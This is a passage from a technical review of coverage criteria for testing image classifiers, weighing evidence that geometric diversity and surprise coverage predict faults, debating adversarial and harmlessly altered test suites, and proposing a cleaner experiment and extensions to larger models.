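| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

(The paper gives 66.64% for the first figure, but its ten individual results average 64.64%.)

The gap of 37 to 39 percentage points is good evidence that the clusters group related errors, but weaker evidence that each cluster has one cause. The clustering took the true and predicted classes into account, so a cluster might consist largely of cats that the network mistook for dogs. Training the network on more such cats, correctly labelled, would probably help it classify the rest of the cluster even if it confused the two animals for several reasons.

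Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the other clusters improved by nearly 30 points because fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. Further training might also have changed many borderline predictions whichever images they added, and the paper reports no comparison run with the original training data alone. The check covered only ten of the 187 clusters for one network and ten of 177 for the other, all large. The researchers say that it validates their fault counts only indirectly.

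Another concern is that VGG-16 features determine the geometric diversity score and largely determine the clusters. Images that are far apart in those features raise geometric diversity and are also more likely to fall into separate clusters. Surprise coverage doesn't have this built-in advantage because it uses the tested network's own neurons.

The researchers checked for a related problem by clustering the entire test set, including the images the networks got right. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters a suite reached and the number of faults. This is some reassurance, but if the test set formed only a few large clusters, almost every random suite would have reached all of them, and the correlation would have been low whether or not the problem existed.

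The results also depended on how the researchers counted faults. In preliminary experiments, reported without figures, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of wrong predictions. They suspected that repeated errors had obscured the link, and geometric diversity did well once they counted clusters of errors.

In small suites, though, the number of errors should be nearly the same as the number of clusters they fall into. Their LeNet-5 network got about 12% of MNIST test images wrong, so a random suite of 100 would contain about 12 errors. If the 85 clusters were equally large, those errors would fall into about 11 of them. In a suite of 1,000, about 122 errors would fall into about 65 clusters, so far more errors would share a cluster. Yet geometric diversity correlated significantly with the number of clusters at every suite size, including 100. The correlation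 at 100 is hard to reconcile with the preliminary result unless a few large clusters contain many of the errors.

Geometric diversity's advantage is consistent but small. In the detailed figures for the same four combinations, its correlations with faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, which Chen and colleagues would call weak. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in diversity account for about 9% of the variation in how suites rank by faults found. Geometric diversity therefore predicts faults better than surprise coverage in this study, but choosing the more diverse of two suites would still often mean choosing the one that finds fewer faults.

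### Adversarial suites and harmless alterations

In the paper that introduced NLC, Yuan and colleagues instead built test suites that they thought they could rank in advance by ability to reveal faults, then checked whether each coverage measure gave the same ranking.

According to Kim and colleagues' 2026 reply, two of the suites consisted entirely of adversarial examples that fooled the network, one made with C&W and the other with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in many small steps. For a third suite, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 random test images in the same ways but without changing the network's predictions. They expected the adversarial suites to have higher coverage than the 10,000 ordinary test images, and the ordinary images higher coverage than the 1,000 harmlessly altered ones.

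Many existing measures ranked the adversarial suites above the ordinary test set, but only NLC also ranked the ordinary set above the harmlessly altered one. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other measures, including surprise coverage, reflected how unusual the altered images were rather than faults. If so, images from a failed attack could still raise a suite's surprise coverage.

In the reply, Kim and colleagues reject both parts of the expected order. They distinguish coverage from fault-finding, so they see no reason for an adversarial suite to have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a large suite that exposes none.

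A test suite can have higher surprise coverage than another and still find fewer faults. For example, 100 adversarial images with surprise scores close to 1.8 might produce 100 errors but fill only one bucket, while ten natural images spread across ten buckets might fill all ten but produce only one error.

They also argue that the harmlessly altered images are useful tests. The alterations push an image towards the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the network is more likely to misclassify it. An image that the current network classifies correctly may therefore reveal a fault introduced by the next round of training.

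### The mutant experiment

Kim and colleagues tested this argument on 101 mutants, or deliberately faulty versions, of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They created the mutants with DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults resembling common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of the mutants, and a harmlessly altered set exposed 46.

This shows that a harmlessly altered suite isn't always the weaker one, which is all they claimed, but it doesn't show that such a suite is stronger. Even if the altered suite exposed the same 44 mutants and two more, those two would be the only evidence of a difference, and if the suites were equally strong, both would favor the same suite half the time by chance.

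The two experiments may not have used comparable suites either. Yuan and colleagues based their expected order partly on the ordinary set being ten times as large as the altered one. Kim and colleagues describe altering "the original test set" and do not mention a sample of 1,000. If their altered set was as large as the ordinary one, that part of Yuan and colleagues' reasoning does not apply to it.

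Kim and colleagues did not calculate surprise coverage for either set, so the experiment can't show whether coverage predicts how many mutants a suite exposes. It does show that the other ways of counting faults can be very incomplete. The alterations left every prediction unchanged, so an error count would be no higher for the altered images than for the originals. Each set also missed more than half of the mutants.

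The reply's distinction between coverage and fault-finding only partly defends surprise coverage, because Kim and colleagues also write that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that tests can detect most of the faults that would otherwise appear in use. They recommend judging criteria by how they respond to suites that differ in their ability to reveal real or planted faults. A good criterion needn't give its highest score to the suite with the most errors, but raising coverage should usually help testers find faults they would have missed.

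### Reconciling the results

Most of the disagreement comes from the kinds of inputs in the suites. On several networks, LSC rose with the share of altered inputs because the alterations moved many activation traces away from the training data and spread their surprise scores over many buckets. The link disappeared when the altered inputs' scores bunched together or stayed among those of natural inputs. In random suites of natural inputs, coverage had little or no detectable link with errors, whether researchers counted individual wrong predictions or clusters of them.

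The raw scores contain information about natural errors, as the ranking experiments showed, but surprise coverage loses much of it. Comparing random suites hides much of the rest, because such suites contain nearly equal shares of errors.

A more informative experiment would deliberately build suites that differ in coverage. A researcher could take one pool of natural images, choose 200 that each fill a different bucket, and compare them with 200 chosen at random. The first suite would probably contain more errors, but perhaps only because its images are more surprising on average. A third suite should therefore match the first suite's average surprise but fill far fewer buckets.

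| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The high-coverage suite finds more faults than both others | Spreading inputs over the range helps in itself |
| It beats the random suite but not the third | The benefit comes from higher average surprise |
| It beats neither | Filling more buckets doesn't help on this network |

Each suite would take the same effort to label. The researcher should count wrong predictions, clusters of errors and mutants, since a suite may do well on one measure and badly on another. Kim and colleagues say the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, so planted faults are the best available substitute.

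### Larger and newer networks

None of these four studies tested surprise coverage on a large language model or a recent large vision model. The largest classifiers they tested were trained on ImageNet, such as VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and LSC and DSC had almost no link with altered inputs on either of those two. In 2026, Asgari and colleagues applied surprise scores to 17 language models, but to select inputs for classification tasks rather than to measure coverage.

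The calculation time also rises quickly. For a suite of 1,000 inputs, Chen and colleagues needed half a minute on average to calculate DSC for the MNIST network, and 42 to 54 minutes for the ImageNet networks. LSC took about 4 minutes for VGG-19 and 12 for ResNet-50.

Models that write text pose other problems besides speed. DSA and the per-class version of LSA need a single predicted class, which a written answer doesn't have. The model also produces a new activation trace for every word or part of a word, so a tester would have to decide which trace to score or how to combine them. The Hyundai project faced a similar problem, with a trace for every pixel, and MDSA made the scores practical to compute. But errors are harder to define for text, because a written answer may be partly right, whereas a pixel has one correct label.
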